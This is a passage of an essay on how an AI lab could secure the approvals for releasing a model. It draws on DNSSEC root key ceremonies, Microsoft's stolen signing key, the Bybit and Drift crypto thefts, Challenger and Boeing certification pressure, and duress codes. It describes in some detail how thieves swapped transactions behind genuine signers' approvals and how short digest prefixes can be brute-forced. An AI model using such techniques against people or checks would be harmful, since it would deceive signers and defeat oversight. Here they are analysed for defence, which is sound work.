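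IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) shows how much evidence a ceremony leaves. IANA published the proposed script for the ceremony at El Segundo on 12 August 2026, a copy annotated during the ceremony, footage from three audit cameras and the device logs. It also broadcast the ceremony live and published the signing computer's operating system with its digest. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a participant describes witnesses watching ICANN staff work in an inner secure zone. Outside auditors also check the controls, and IANA (2026) reports that they have found no exceptions in sixteen consecutive audits.

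The witnesses can't see inside the module, so they depend on the logs and the signatures it produces to tell what happened there. But an outsider can still establish years later who was in the room and whether they followed the script, which is better evidence than an auditor at Aldermoor is likely to have.

### Backups and a jammed safe

IANA keeps encrypted backups of the root key at both sites. If no working module is left, it needs a second key to restore a backup. It has split that key among seven outsiders, called recovery key share holders, and any five of them can rebuild it. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share.

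A backup is also one more thing to steal. If anyone loses track of a backup while moving a new key between the sites, IANA has to treat that key as compromised and never use it, even if the backup is found soon afterward.

Aldermoor has three kinds of key, each with different backup needs. Frey's approval key has no copy, because she has a second security key with its own key pair. If the lab loses the register key, it can create a new one and enrol its approvers again, which is only an inconvenience. But if it loses the key that unlocks Moor-2's weights, its encrypted copies of the weights become useless. That key needs a backup at a second site that several people must act together to restore.

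In February 2020, the day before a ceremony at El Segundo, staff discovered they couldn't open one of the safes. The ceremony took place a few days late, after a locksmith drilled the safe open. Bringing more crypto officers to California would not have helped, because they all needed the same safe.

The delay mattered because signatures made with the root key expire. Each is valid for at most 21 days, and the officers normally can't make signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. This limits the harm from a bad signature, but if ceremonies stopped for long enough, DNSSEC would stop working. When the pandemic made travel difficult a few weeks later, IANA changed its policy to let officers sign further ahead in an emergency. The operators of both sets of keys and their senior management have to agree, and IANA keeps the extra signatures locked up until they are needed.

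Aldermoor should similarly decide before an emergency who may relax its rules, and which ones. If the approvers can't meet for a month, the lab could extend an existing approval for a short time, but it shouldn't approve a new model with fewer signatures.

### Replacing the root key

IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists the four root keys so far and the schedule for the latest change:

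| Key | Created | Signed the root | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSK-2010 | June 2010 | July 2010 to October 2018 | Revoked in January 2019 |
| KSK-2017 | October 2016 | October 2018 to October 2026 | IANA plans to revoke it on 11 January 2027 |
| KSK-2023 | April 2023 | Never | Abandoned |
| KSK-2024 | April 2024 | Since 11 October 2026 | In use |

IANA would like to change the key every three years, but the first two keys each stayed in use for about eight. It postponed the first change from 2017 to 2018. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends) explains that the pandemic delayed the second change, and that IANA then dropped the key it had created in 2023 because the hardware for it was reaching the end of its support.

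IANA published KSK-2024 in January 2025, 21 months before starting to use it. Automatically updating resolvers accept a new key only if the old key has signed it and they have seen it for at least 30 days. Someone who stole the old key would therefore have to keep announcing a false key for a month without anyone stopping them.

Aldermoor could also require a new approver's key to be in the log for a week before the gate accepts it. An intruder who got his own key into the register would have to stay unnoticed for that week.

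On 15 October 2026 ICANN announced that the key change had gone as planned but that some systems had reported problems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry. In Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an administrator reported that email got stuck because older mail servers couldn't find domains protected by DNSSEC, and a user found that his router had only the old key. Before the change, ICANN had found that over 95 per cent of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key.

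Revoking the old key takes longer than replacing it because copies of its public key are all over the world, including in that router. At Aldermoor, only the gate, the outside evaluator and perhaps a few auditors use the approvers' public keys, so the lab can revoke a key within minutes.

### Two keys from the same year

Microsoft's stolen key and KSK-2017 both date from 2016, and KSK-2017 stayed in use for longer. A copy of Microsoft's key got out, and the company's systems still accepted the old key. If Microsoft had retired it in 2021 as planned, the copy would have been useless in 2023. There is no sign that anybody broke either key by calculation, which is the usual risk that replacing a key is meant to reduce. *Rolling the Root Key* (Huston, 2026) explains that an attacker has as long to break a key as its owner spends using it.

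Microsoft stopped rotating its keys because of an outage. ICANN had even more reason to fear one, since a failed key change could have made a large part of the internet unreachable for many users. So at the August 2026 ceremony, the officers made signatures for changing to the new key, for keeping the old one longer, and for backing out of the change. Aldermoor should likewise test a new register key while the old one still works, so that nobody is afraid to make the switch.

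However, Microsoft couldn't have used a ceremony for its tokens, because people log in at all hours and three officers can't gather for each login. Microsoft has to rely on automatic rotation and hardware that doesn't release the key. Aldermoor's key for unlocking the weights can't depend on a ceremony either, because production servers need it whenever they restart.

The register key is much more like the DNS root key. Aldermoor changes its approvers only a few times a year, so it can hold a small ceremony each time. The hardware module would sign a new register only when three of five key holders are present. The five could be two board members, the company secretary, the outside evaluator and a retired judge. None would be an approver. They would follow a written script in front of a camera, and the evaluator would leave with a copy of the recording.

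### What a threshold can and can't do

The benefit of a 3-of-5 rule is easy to calculate if the five keys really are independent. Suppose that each approver's key has a 2% chance of compromise in a given year, and that each approver is unavailable 5% of the time. These numbers are invented for illustration, not measured. An attacker needs at least three keys, and there are ten ways to pick three out of five:

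10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008

The first term is the chance that he gets exactly three keys, and the other two give the chances of four and five. The total is about 0.008%, compared with 2% for a sole key. The same formula with 5% instead of 2% gives the chance that three or more approvers are away, which leaves too few to sign. This is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single approver.

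Now suppose there is also a 0.5% chance each year that one shared system exposes all the keys at once.

| Rule | Enough separate keys compromised | Too few approvers available | Compromise including the shared system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sole key | 2% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.003% | 0.88% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% | 0.51% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 2.3% | 0.50% |

When three of five approvers must sign, the shared system accounts for nearly all of the risk. Requiring a fourth signature hardly reduces that risk, but makes it about 20 times as likely that the lab can't release anything. Aldermoor would do better to find out what its five approvers have in common. They might all have the same model of security key, or the same IT department might be able to replace their keys. All five also see every record through the same approvals page, a weakness that thieves exploited in the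 Bybit case.

I don't put much weight on the 0.5%, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. A shared failure is a bigger risk than separate thefts if it is likelier than about once in 13,000 years, and few people would claim that their IT department is that reliable.

Absences have shared causes too. The pandemic kept many people at home at once, and the jammed safe stopped every officer. Aldermoor's approvers may all be at the same conference. So the real chance of failing to find three approvers is probably higher than 0.12%.

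The calculation also assumes that five people are eligible. With Haddad's old post vacant and Bielak excluded, only Frey, Pritchard and Goh could approve Moor-2, so the rule was 3-of-3 in practice. If each is unavailable 5% of the time, at least one is missing about 14% of the time. Filling the vacant post would help Aldermoor much more than writing a new rule.

Replacing keys regularly reduces the risk. Using the same numbers, if the approvers keep their keys for five years and nobody notices any thefts, an attacker has about a 0.76% chance of having three by the end, since he can steal one in the first year and another in the fourth. If the approvers replace their keys every year, he has to start again each time, and his chance over the five years falls to about 0.04%. A shared system that exposes the new keys as well would cancel most of this benefit.

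### Approvals signed before anyone noticed the theft

When Microsoft found the forged tokens, it invalidated every credential derived from the stolen key. That is reasonable for logins, because a legitimate user can log in again. If Aldermoor cancelled everything Frey had ever signed, it would have to withdraw Moor-2 from 40 customers, even if Frey's key was stolen long after the approval.

To sort Frey's signatures, the lab needs to know when each one first appeared in the log and when the lab was last sure that she had her key.

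Suppose that Aldermoor inspects its approvers' security keys every quarter, and that Frey had hers on 1 April 2027. On 20 May she finds that the one for approvals is missing. The lab revokes it the same day and treats her signatures as follows:

| First appeared in the log | Treatment |
|---|---|
| By 1 April | Counts, unless Frey's monthly list raised doubts |
| After 1 April, but before the revocation | Doesn't count until Frey confirms it in person with a new key |
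| After the revocation | Rejected, and the security team investigates |

Frey approved Moor-2 on 8 March, and the evaluator received the log's root that evening, so the approval stands. The exemption for the faster version of Moor-2 dates from 20 April and needs review. Until Frey has reread the record and confirmed her signature, the gate counts only two approvals and moves customers back to the March version. If she says she never signed it, the lab should compare her account with the minutes and building records, particularly if the faster version has caused trouble in the meantime.

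Any attempt to use the key after it is revoked is useful evidence. Microsoft kept watching for its stolen key after invalidating it. Its own systems had stopped signing with that key, so every new attempt to use it had to come from the hackers. This helped the company work out the extent of the intrusion.

This method depends on knowing roughly when the theft happened. Frey can notice that a security key is missing, but if someone copies a key from a computer, the original is still there and the owner may not know about the theft. Microsoft couldn't determine when its key was stolen. If Microsoft's key had been used to sign approvals, every approval signed with it since 2016 would have been in doubt. Aldermoor should therefore keep its keys in hardware that prevents them from being copied out, and keep its logs for at least as long as anyone might rely on the approvals.

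If the register key itself is stolen, the lab has to check every version of the register signed after the last date the key was known to be safe. The evaluator has a timestamped copy of each version, so the lab can go back to the last one it trusts, create a new register key and have the approvers enrol again in person. Any release that depended on an approver added after that version needs a fresh approval.

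## The Bybit theft: genuine signers who approved the wrong thing

Unlike the hackers who stole Microsoft's key, the thieves who robbed Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, had no key, so they got Bybit's own people to sign. They took about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea five days later (FBI, *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). At least three authorised people had approved the transaction with their own devices, thinking they were moving money between two of Bybit's wallets.

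### How the thieves changed the page

Bybit kept more than 400,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a wallet that was a program on that network. The program carried out a transaction only if at least three signers had approved it. The signers reviewed transactions on a website run by Safe, a maker of wallet software. They signed with hardware wallets, small devices that hold a private key and usually have a screen.

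Investigators hired by Safe and Bybit reconstructed most of what happened. The dates below come from The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* and Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack*.

1. On 4 February a Safe developer downloaded what looked like a stock-market simulator. It infected the developer's laptop.
2. The thieves copied the developer's login sessions for the cloud service that hosted Safe's website, which got them past the second login factor. They worked during the developer's usual hours to avoid attention.
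3. On 18 February they placed two programs of their own on the Ethereum network.
4. On 19 February they changed the code of Safe's website.
5. On 21 February Bybit began a routine transfer and three people signed. The thieves emptied the wallet and removed their code from the website two minutes later.

The new code acted only when someone was using one of Bybit's wallets, so Safe's other customers noticed no change. When a Bybit signer went to sign a transaction, the code swapped it for a different one and sent that to the signer's device. Once it had the signature, it put the original transaction back. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked this out from the code.

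| | What the page showed | What the device signed |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Another Bybit wallet | A program written by the thieves |
| Type of operation | 0, an ordinary payment | 1, run the recipient's program with this wallet's powers |
| Effect | Move some ether | Replace the wallet's own program |

After the third signature, the wallet ran the thieves' program, which let them withdraw everything without further approvals. The thieves had named the function that made this change "transfer", so even the raw data looked like a payment.

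### Why the devices didn't reveal it

A hardware wallet with its own screen should protect against a false web page, because the signer can compare the two. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last person to sign, said in a livestream that he had checked the website's address and that the transaction looked right on the site. According to CertiK, he said he hadn't checked the data on his device before signing. An investigator at the analysis firm Chainalysis said in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, that the signers in general hadn't checked the data on their devices before signing.

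Zhou should have checked the screen, but it isn't clear that this would have prevented the theft, because he would also have needed to know what to look for. Rivas and colleagues, of the security firm NCC Group, displayed an example of such a transaction on a different brand of device. It listed the separate fields, but the important ones were long strings of characters. The clearest warning was a field containing a 1, where a payment has a 0, but in January Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction that also had a 1. Simpler devices show only a digest, which nobody can interpret.

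GridPlus argues that comparing digests wouldn't have helped either, because the altered page could have displayed a false digest to match. The company sells a rival device and has an interest in making others look useless, but it is right about this. A comparison helps only if the second digest comes from a computer the thieves don't control.

A computer could easily have caught the mismatch between the transaction and its signature. After the first person signed, the altered page sent Safe's server the original, harmless-looking transaction with the signature for the malicious one. Rivas and colleagues infer that the server accepted the two without checking that they matched, and passed the transaction to the remaining signers. Safe has since added the check, and Rivas and colleagues confirmed that the server now rejects mismatched pairs.

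Thieves had used this method before the Bybit theft. In October 2024 they took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending platform that required approval from three of eleven signers, according to Halborn, a security firm. The thieves had infected several developers' laptops, which displayed harmless transactions while the developers' hardware wallets signed malicious ones. Radiant had simulated the transactions before signing and found nothing wrong (Crowdfund Insider's *Radiant Capital Shares Update After Sophisticated Cyberattack Leading to $50M in Losses*). Safe then advised signers to use hardware wallets from different makers, such as Ledger and Trezor, connected through a trusted interface (Coinlive). But Radiant's signers already used wallets from both makers, as The Block reported, so the advice works only if the interface can be trusted.

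### What you see is what you sign

People who sign on paper sign the sheet they have read, but a digital signature covers bytes, which a program has to display in readable form. Whoever controls that program can show the signer one thing and have her sign another. Security engineers call the property that was missing at Bybit "what you see is what you sign". Bybit's signers were who they claimed to be, so better proof of identity would not have provided it.

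One remedy is a device that describes the transaction in plain words on its own screen. This was hard at Bybit because the wallet accepted almost any instruction, including one to replace its own program, and no small device can explain every possible program. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit should have used a simpler wallet that could only make payments. The screen could then have shown an amount and a recipient. More importantly, the instruction that enabled the theft would have been impossible, however carelessly anyone signed. Limiting what an approval can do therefore seems the best of the remedies, though it takes away some flexibility.

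Signers also have to trust the device. Thieves stole at least $86 million from people who had apparently bought Ledger wallets from a reseller in Southeast Asia, according to White's *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets*. Researchers who opened some of the devices found an extra chip and an antenna that sent the owners' secrets to the thieves. An AI lab should buy its approvers' devices directly from the manufacturer.

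Signers could also recompute the digest on a separate machine, but people are bad at comparing long strings. Some thieves exploit this by creating an address that begins and ends like one the victim often pays, hoping the victim will copy it from a list of past payments. Most of these attempts fail, but they cost very little. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University counted more than 270 million of them between July 2022 and June 2024, with losses of at least $83.8 million (Kikar HaShabbat's *גניבה מתוחכמת*).

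The same trick would work on Aldermoor's digests if people checked only the short form, such as 7c1e…a940. It shows eight characters with 16 possible values each:

16⁸ ≈ 4.3 billion

An intruder can add invisible spaces to a false record, compute its digest and try again until the eight characters match. This takes about 16⁸ (4.3 billion) attempts, which a good graphics card can make in seconds. Matching all 64 characters would take about 16⁶⁴ attempts, more than any computer could make. Aldermoor's staff can use the short form in conversation, but software should compare the full digests.

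Bybit's three signers could also have used different programs to view the transaction, so that the thieves would have had to alter several programs instead of one. This would have reduced the shared risk that made a 3-of-5 rule so much weaker in the earlier calculation, but someone would have had to maintain all the programs.

A delay between the last signature and the transaction gives people time to find a mistake. Drift, a trading platform on the Solana network, had no delay. On 1 April 2026 it lost about $285 million after thieves misled two of its five authorised signers, enough to approve a transaction under its rules. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) explains that signed transactions on Solana normally expire quickly, but the thieves used a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely, which let them collect signatures in advance. Drift changed its group of signers on 27 March,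 which made the old signatures useless, but the thieves obtained new ones within three days.

BlockSec's advice to combine a delay with approvals that expire makes sense, although the company sells monitoring services and wrote its analysis two days after the Drift theft, before Drift had published a full account. The delay helps only if someone checks the pending transaction without relying on the same altered page.

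### What Bybit changed, and later thefts

Bybit says it completed nine security audits within a month and adopted more than 50 new measures. Security experts now supervise each authorisation from start to finish, and the company splits its keys into shares and uses hardware security modules (Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025)). The source is a press release, so outsiders can't tell how well the measures work. The supervision could help if the experts view the transaction on a separate system. Splitting keys wouldn't have prevented the theft, because the thieves didn't need to steal a key.

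Safe's new check removes one weakness, but the Drift theft shows that thieves can still mislead genuine signers elsewhere. Binance, another exchange, suffered an even larger loss in October 2026. It put the total impact at about $6.3 billion and said that around $3 billion had been frozen. Binance's first findings suggest that an attacker used an engineer's laptop to reach an internal service and submit withdrawals, and the company found no evidence of a leaked key (Binance's *Security Incident Update*). It hasn't publicly established whether anyone approved the withdrawals, and if nobody did, the attacker didn't have to deceive a signer.

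### Three honest approvers at Aldermoor

Bybit's signers could at least have learned what a normal payment looks like. Nobody can recognise Moor-2 by looking at the billions of numbers in its weights, so Frey, Goh and Pritchard have to rely on a report and a digest that other people give them.

Suppose an intruder controls Aldermoor's approvals page on Monday 8 March. The page shows Frey, Goh and Pritchard the expected record, with the cyberattack filter on. But when each of them touches their security key, the page sends the key a challenge made from another record, in which the filter is off and the condition requiring it is missing. The gate finds three valid approvals and settings that match the signed record. It also finds a genuine test result for those settings, because the evaluator tested Moor-2 both with and without the filter.

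To catch this, each approver needs a second computer that doesn't depend on the approvals site. The procedure could be as follows:

1. The outside evaluator sends the record for request 118 straight to the second computer, and Frey reads it there.
2. Frey signs on the approvals site as usual.
3. The second computer fetches her signed response from the log, recomputes the challenge from the record she has read, and compares the two.
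4. If they differ, she halts the launch, which any approver can do alone.

The engineer doesn't load the model until the next morning, so there is time for this. Aldermoor should make such a gap a rule.

An intruder might display "Something went wrong, please touch your key again". The first touch would sign the false record and the second would sign the real one, and the intruder could then show Frey's computer only the second response. Her computer should therefore check every response the site has logged in her name, and the gate should refuse any response that isn't in the log. Frey should also treat an unexpected request for a second touch as a warning.

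These checks don't help if the record identifies the wrong model, for example because someone entered the digest of weights that the engineers had trained further after the tests. The page shows the record accurately, and the approvers sign exactly what they see. The gate would detect that the evaluator tested different weights, but Frey's second computer should make the same comparison before she signs. Otherwise she might spend days considering a report about another model.

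A faulty report is harder to detect. Suppose Moor-2 completed 14 of the evaluator's 50 test attacks, but an employee writes "4 of 50" in Aldermoor's safety report, by mistake or on purpose. The lab computes the report's digest, e58a…21cc, from the faulty version, so every later comparison succeeds.

In this case, an approver has to check the original results. The record also contains the digest of the evaluator's own signed results, and anyone who opens those results will find the number 14. Aldermoor could ask the evaluator to read the final safety report and sign a statement that it presents her results correctly. For tests that only Aldermoor's staff ran, the evaluator could repeat a small random sample.

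If a bad approval still gets through, the staged launch limits the damage, because only two customers can use Moor-2 for the first two days. Aldermoor also includes the purpose in each challenge, so an intruder can't use a release approval to change the gate's rules, the way the thieves changed the rules of Bybit's wallet.

### Approving without reading

All of this assumes that the approvers read what they sign. In an experiment published as *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Its terms of service would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Ninety-eight per cent missed the clauses planted in the terms, including one under which users would give up their first-born child as payment.

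People who approve an AI model have far more reason to read than students joining a free website, so the figure for them should be much lower. But high stakes don't guarantee attention. Zhou didn't check the small screen before signing for a wallet that held more than a billion dollars, perhaps because the transfer was routine.

Long reports make the problem worse. If the 200-page safety report has 400 words on each page, someone who reads 250 words a minute needs more than five hours to read it, and Bielak signed after four minutes. The approvals site could block signatures until a day after the report arrives and record how long each person has it open. That record would expose the most obvious cases, but having the report open doesn't prove that anyone is reading it.

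Aldermoor could get better evidence by asking each approver to write a few sentences before signing, describing the most worrying result in their own words and explaining why they accept it. The answer would become part of the signed record. If Frey mistakenly wrote that Moor-2 completed 4 of 50 attacks, the evaluator could correct her before the launch. An approver in a hurry could still have an assistant or a language model write the answer. An auditor who suspects this can ask the approver about the result in person, preferably soon after they sign.

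## Challenger and sign-offs given under pressure

An approver can read the correct record on an uncompromised device and still sign against her own judgment. On the evening of 27 January 1986, Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because of the expected cold. About two hours later, one of its vice-presidents signed a recommendation to launch. His signature was genuine, and he had the authority to give it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

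### The evening before the launch

The boosters came in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the evening from the participants' testimony. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and afterwards engineers found soot between the two rings, which meant gas had got past the first.

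Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, argued on a conference call with NASA that cold rubber is harder and seals more slowly. He compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. Someone on the call replied that gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly said the damage on the cold flight had been much worse, but he couldn't quantify the danger and had no further data.

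Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then recommended not launching below 53°F. Two managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, objected. George Hardy said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy said something to the effect that they might have to wait until April. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch, and Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line.

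The break lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again with a sketch and photographs until they realised nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. According to Boisjoly, Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, then decided to recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that nobody asked for his view on the final decision.

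Kilminster read the new recommendation to NASA at about 11 p.m. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke up. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, assumed that he would have to sign the launch recommendation, and refused. He told a reporter 30 years later that refusing had put his job and career at risk, according to LAist. He told the Rogers Commission that nobody had overruled him. He wouldn't sign because he thought the engineers who understood the problem should decide. His refusal didn't stop the launch, because Kilminster, who was also authorised to sign for Thiokol, signed in Utah and faxed the page to Florida.

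### What the signed page left out

The fax arrived at 11:27 p.m. according to McDonald's notes, which the Rogers Commission published, and at about 11:45 according to the commission's own chronology. Everyone had spent the evening arguing about how cold was too cold, and McDonald was surprised that the signed page recommended launching the next day without specifying a minimum temperature. If the form had had a field for the lowest acceptable temperature, Kilminster would have had to enter a figure far below 53°F and sign it.

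The page also didn't show that the company had given the opposite advice two hours earlier, or that its engineers still objected. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, saw it at about 5 a.m. He knew that some people at Thiokol had initially advised against launching below 53°F, but he didn't tell the officials responsible for the launch. One of his reasons was that he had seen a document signed by Kilminster indicating that the cold would not be a significant problem, so a valid signature made a senior official less likely to ask questions.

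Reinartz had decided not to take the matter to the next level of management. Late that night he and Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and discussed the ships that were to recover the boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings. Aldrich, Gene Thomas (the launch director), Jesse Moore (NASA's head of space flight) and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he wouldn't have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

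Moore, Aldrich and Thomas had no warning from earlier paperwork either. After O-ring damage on a flight in 1985, Mulloy had imposed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it six times in a row. They didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. The readiness certificates for Challenger filled several inches of paper but didn't mention the O-ring problem.

Another contractor, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch tower. The president of its shuttle division told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe, but one of them told the meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich didn't take this as a refusal, and the commission also found it ambiguous. The ice didn't cause the accident. To avoid a similar misunderstanding, Aldermoor's form should let approvers approve,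 approve with conditions or refuse, and anyone still unsure should refuse for the time being.

### Pressure or habit

The commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging, and against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Lund said that Thiokol normally had to prove its boosters were ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and it couldn't. McDonald also felt pressure. Mason said NASA's remarks hadn't made much difference to him, and pointed to tests in which O-rings had sealed even with large pieces cut out of them.

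*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan also started from it, because she wanted an example of organisational misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she examined three of the most controversial rule violations in the report and found that NASA's own rules had allowed what the managers did. She started again, using an archive of more than 122,000 pages, and concluded that the cause was "mistake, not misconduct".

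Vaughan calls the process behind the mistake the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found damage that the design didn't allow for, studied it, made changes and declared the remaining risk acceptable. When the next shuttle came back safely, that level of damage became the standard for judging the flight after it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that on the evening before the launch, the engineers didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe.

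If Vaughan is right, protecting Lund from pressure might not have been enough, because he and his colleagues had already accepted O-ring damage on earlier flights. But her account doesn't make the pressure irrelevant, because the managers reversed their advice within half an hour of hearing that their customer was appalled, and Lund said the exchange had changed what he thought he had to prove.

The same drift could happen at Aldermoor without anyone threatening the approvers. Suppose the first version of Moor-2's filter misses 1% of cyberattack requests, and each new version misses 1.5 times as many as the last. The approvers might accept each increase as small, but after five new versions the filter misses about 7.6% (1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6). The approval record should therefore show the original limit next to the latest result, along with every waiver since.

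In a mild example from October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The reason is plausible, and Anthropic was open about the change. But when a lab relaxes a rule it has just failed to meet, its approvers should still be able to see the old rule.

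### Boeing staff who certify aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check aircraft on its behalf. They have to be able to tell Boeing that an aircraft doesn't comply, even though Boeing sets their pay. Aldermoor's approvers are in much the same position.

After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, a US House committee investigated the aircraft's certification. Its 2020 report describes a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees authorized to do certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions and doesn't show how many people signed something they shouldn't have. Still, if more than a quarter worry about reporting pressure, a company can't conclude from a lack of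 complaints that there isn't any.

Congress responded in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act prohibits supervisors at makers of large aircraft from interfering with these employees' work for the FAA, and violators can face civil penalties. Interference includes harassment, threats, and assigning duties that conflict with the certification work. The rule on conflicting duties would apply to someone like Bielak, who has to deliver Moor-2 on time and also judge whether it is ready. The law holds the person who applies the pressure responsible, so less depends on whether the signer resists it.

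It hasn't ended the problem. In February 2024 an expert panel reported to the FAA that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the order in which they furloughed staff. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for several alleged violations. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX so the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft didn't comply.

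### Violence, blackmail and the boss

A kidnapper, a blackmailer or a chief executive can make Frey sign a statement she doesn't believe, but a defence against one may not work against another.

Aldermoor could use a duress code against a kidnapper. The code appears to work normally but secretly raises an alarm. Ordinary security keys have no second PIN that could serve as a duress code, so Frey would get an extra duress key that looks the same as her approval key. When she touches it, the approvals site displays "approved", but the gate doesn't count the approval and alerts the security team. Only the gate and the outside evaluator hold a record of which of her public keys belongs to the duress key.

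The kidnapper may know that such keys exist and watch for signs that she has used one. Suppose he thinks it is equally likely that she obeyed or raised the alarm. The gate holds up every duress approval and, as camouflage, a random one in five genuine ones. If he sees a delay, the probability that she raised the alarm is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%

If the gate instead delays every release by two days, he learns nothing from the delay, and the police have two days to find her. After that he will notice that Moor-2 hasn't launched.

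Blackmail is harder to deal with because the threat doesn't end when Frey gets home. If she raises the alarm, the blackmailer may publish whatever he has on her, and even if he doesn't, the lab's investigators may find it. She will probably ask for help only if she trusts the lab to keep her secret and not dismiss her for it. Aldermoor could let her withdraw from a decision without giving a reason, and have an outside lawyer handle such cases.

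The chief executive can apply pressure without making threats, for example by mentioning that 40 customers are waiting and that he is deciding on bonuses next week. Frey probably wouldn't use a duress key against her own boss, and the security team that received the alarm would work for him too. Lund wouldn't have used one either, because he had come to believe he was making a reasonable management decision.

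Requiring several signatures doesn't necessarily help. Thiokol's four managers agreed unanimously, so a rule requiring three of them would have changed nothing. They worked for the same company, depended on the same customer and sat in the same room. Requiring one signature from an engineer who had studied the seals might have stopped the recommendation to launch.

| Defence | Violence | Blackmail | Career pressure |
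|---|---|---|---|
| Duress key | Useful if she can use it unnoticed | She may fear that her secret will come out | Nearly useless |
| Two-day delay | Gives the police time | Gives her time to get advice | Gives her time to reconsider, but also gives the boss more time to press her |
| Approvers in different places | Strong | Helps if he has material on only one of them | Weak, since a boss can phone them all |
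| Approvers with different bosses | No effect | No effect | Strong |
| Sealed objection | Helps if she is unobserved when she sends it | Helps a little | Useful |

A sealed objection lets an approver object privately while still signing. With each signature, every approver sends the outside evaluator an encrypted message that says either "no concern" or "please stop and ask me". The messages must be the same length and everyone must always send one, or the chief executive could tell from the traffic who objected. An objection holds the release until the evaluator has spoken to the approver alone. It shouldn't block the release permanently, because then one person could stop any model without explaining why.

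There are only five approvers, so the chief executive may be able to guess who objected. Goh Wei Ling is in a better position because she answers to the board, so he can't set her pay. Aldermoor should require every release to be signed by her or another approver who doesn't report to him.

### Why the voting method transfers badly

Election researchers have worked on coercion for decades. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2002), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, considered a coercer who can order someone to vote a certain way, abstain or even hand over her secret keys. They call an election system coercion-resistant if he can't find out whether she obeyed. Their method uses fake credentials:

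1. When a voter registers, she receives a secret credential, and the officials put an encrypted copy on a public list.
2. If someone coerces her, she invents a fake credential and votes with it in front of him, or gives it to him. The system accepts the vote without complaint.
3. She votes again with her real credential when she is alone.
4. After the election, the officials' computers shuffle the encrypted votes, discard those whose credentials aren't on the list and count the rest. They compare the credentials in encrypted form, so nobody can tell whose votes they discarded.

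The coercer sees only the total, and one missing vote among thousands doesn't show up in it. But the voter needs some time away from him. Simpler systems that let her replace a coerced vote with a later one have the same weakness, because he can force her to vote at the last minute.

Aldermoor releases a model once it has three approvals. If Frey's approval is fake and the lab needed it to reach three, Moor-2 doesn't launch, and everyone can see that. A larger group of approvers would make her harder to identify, but it would also defeat the purpose of the record, which is to let an auditor establish that Frey herself approved Moor-2. An election, by contrast, has to hide who chose what.

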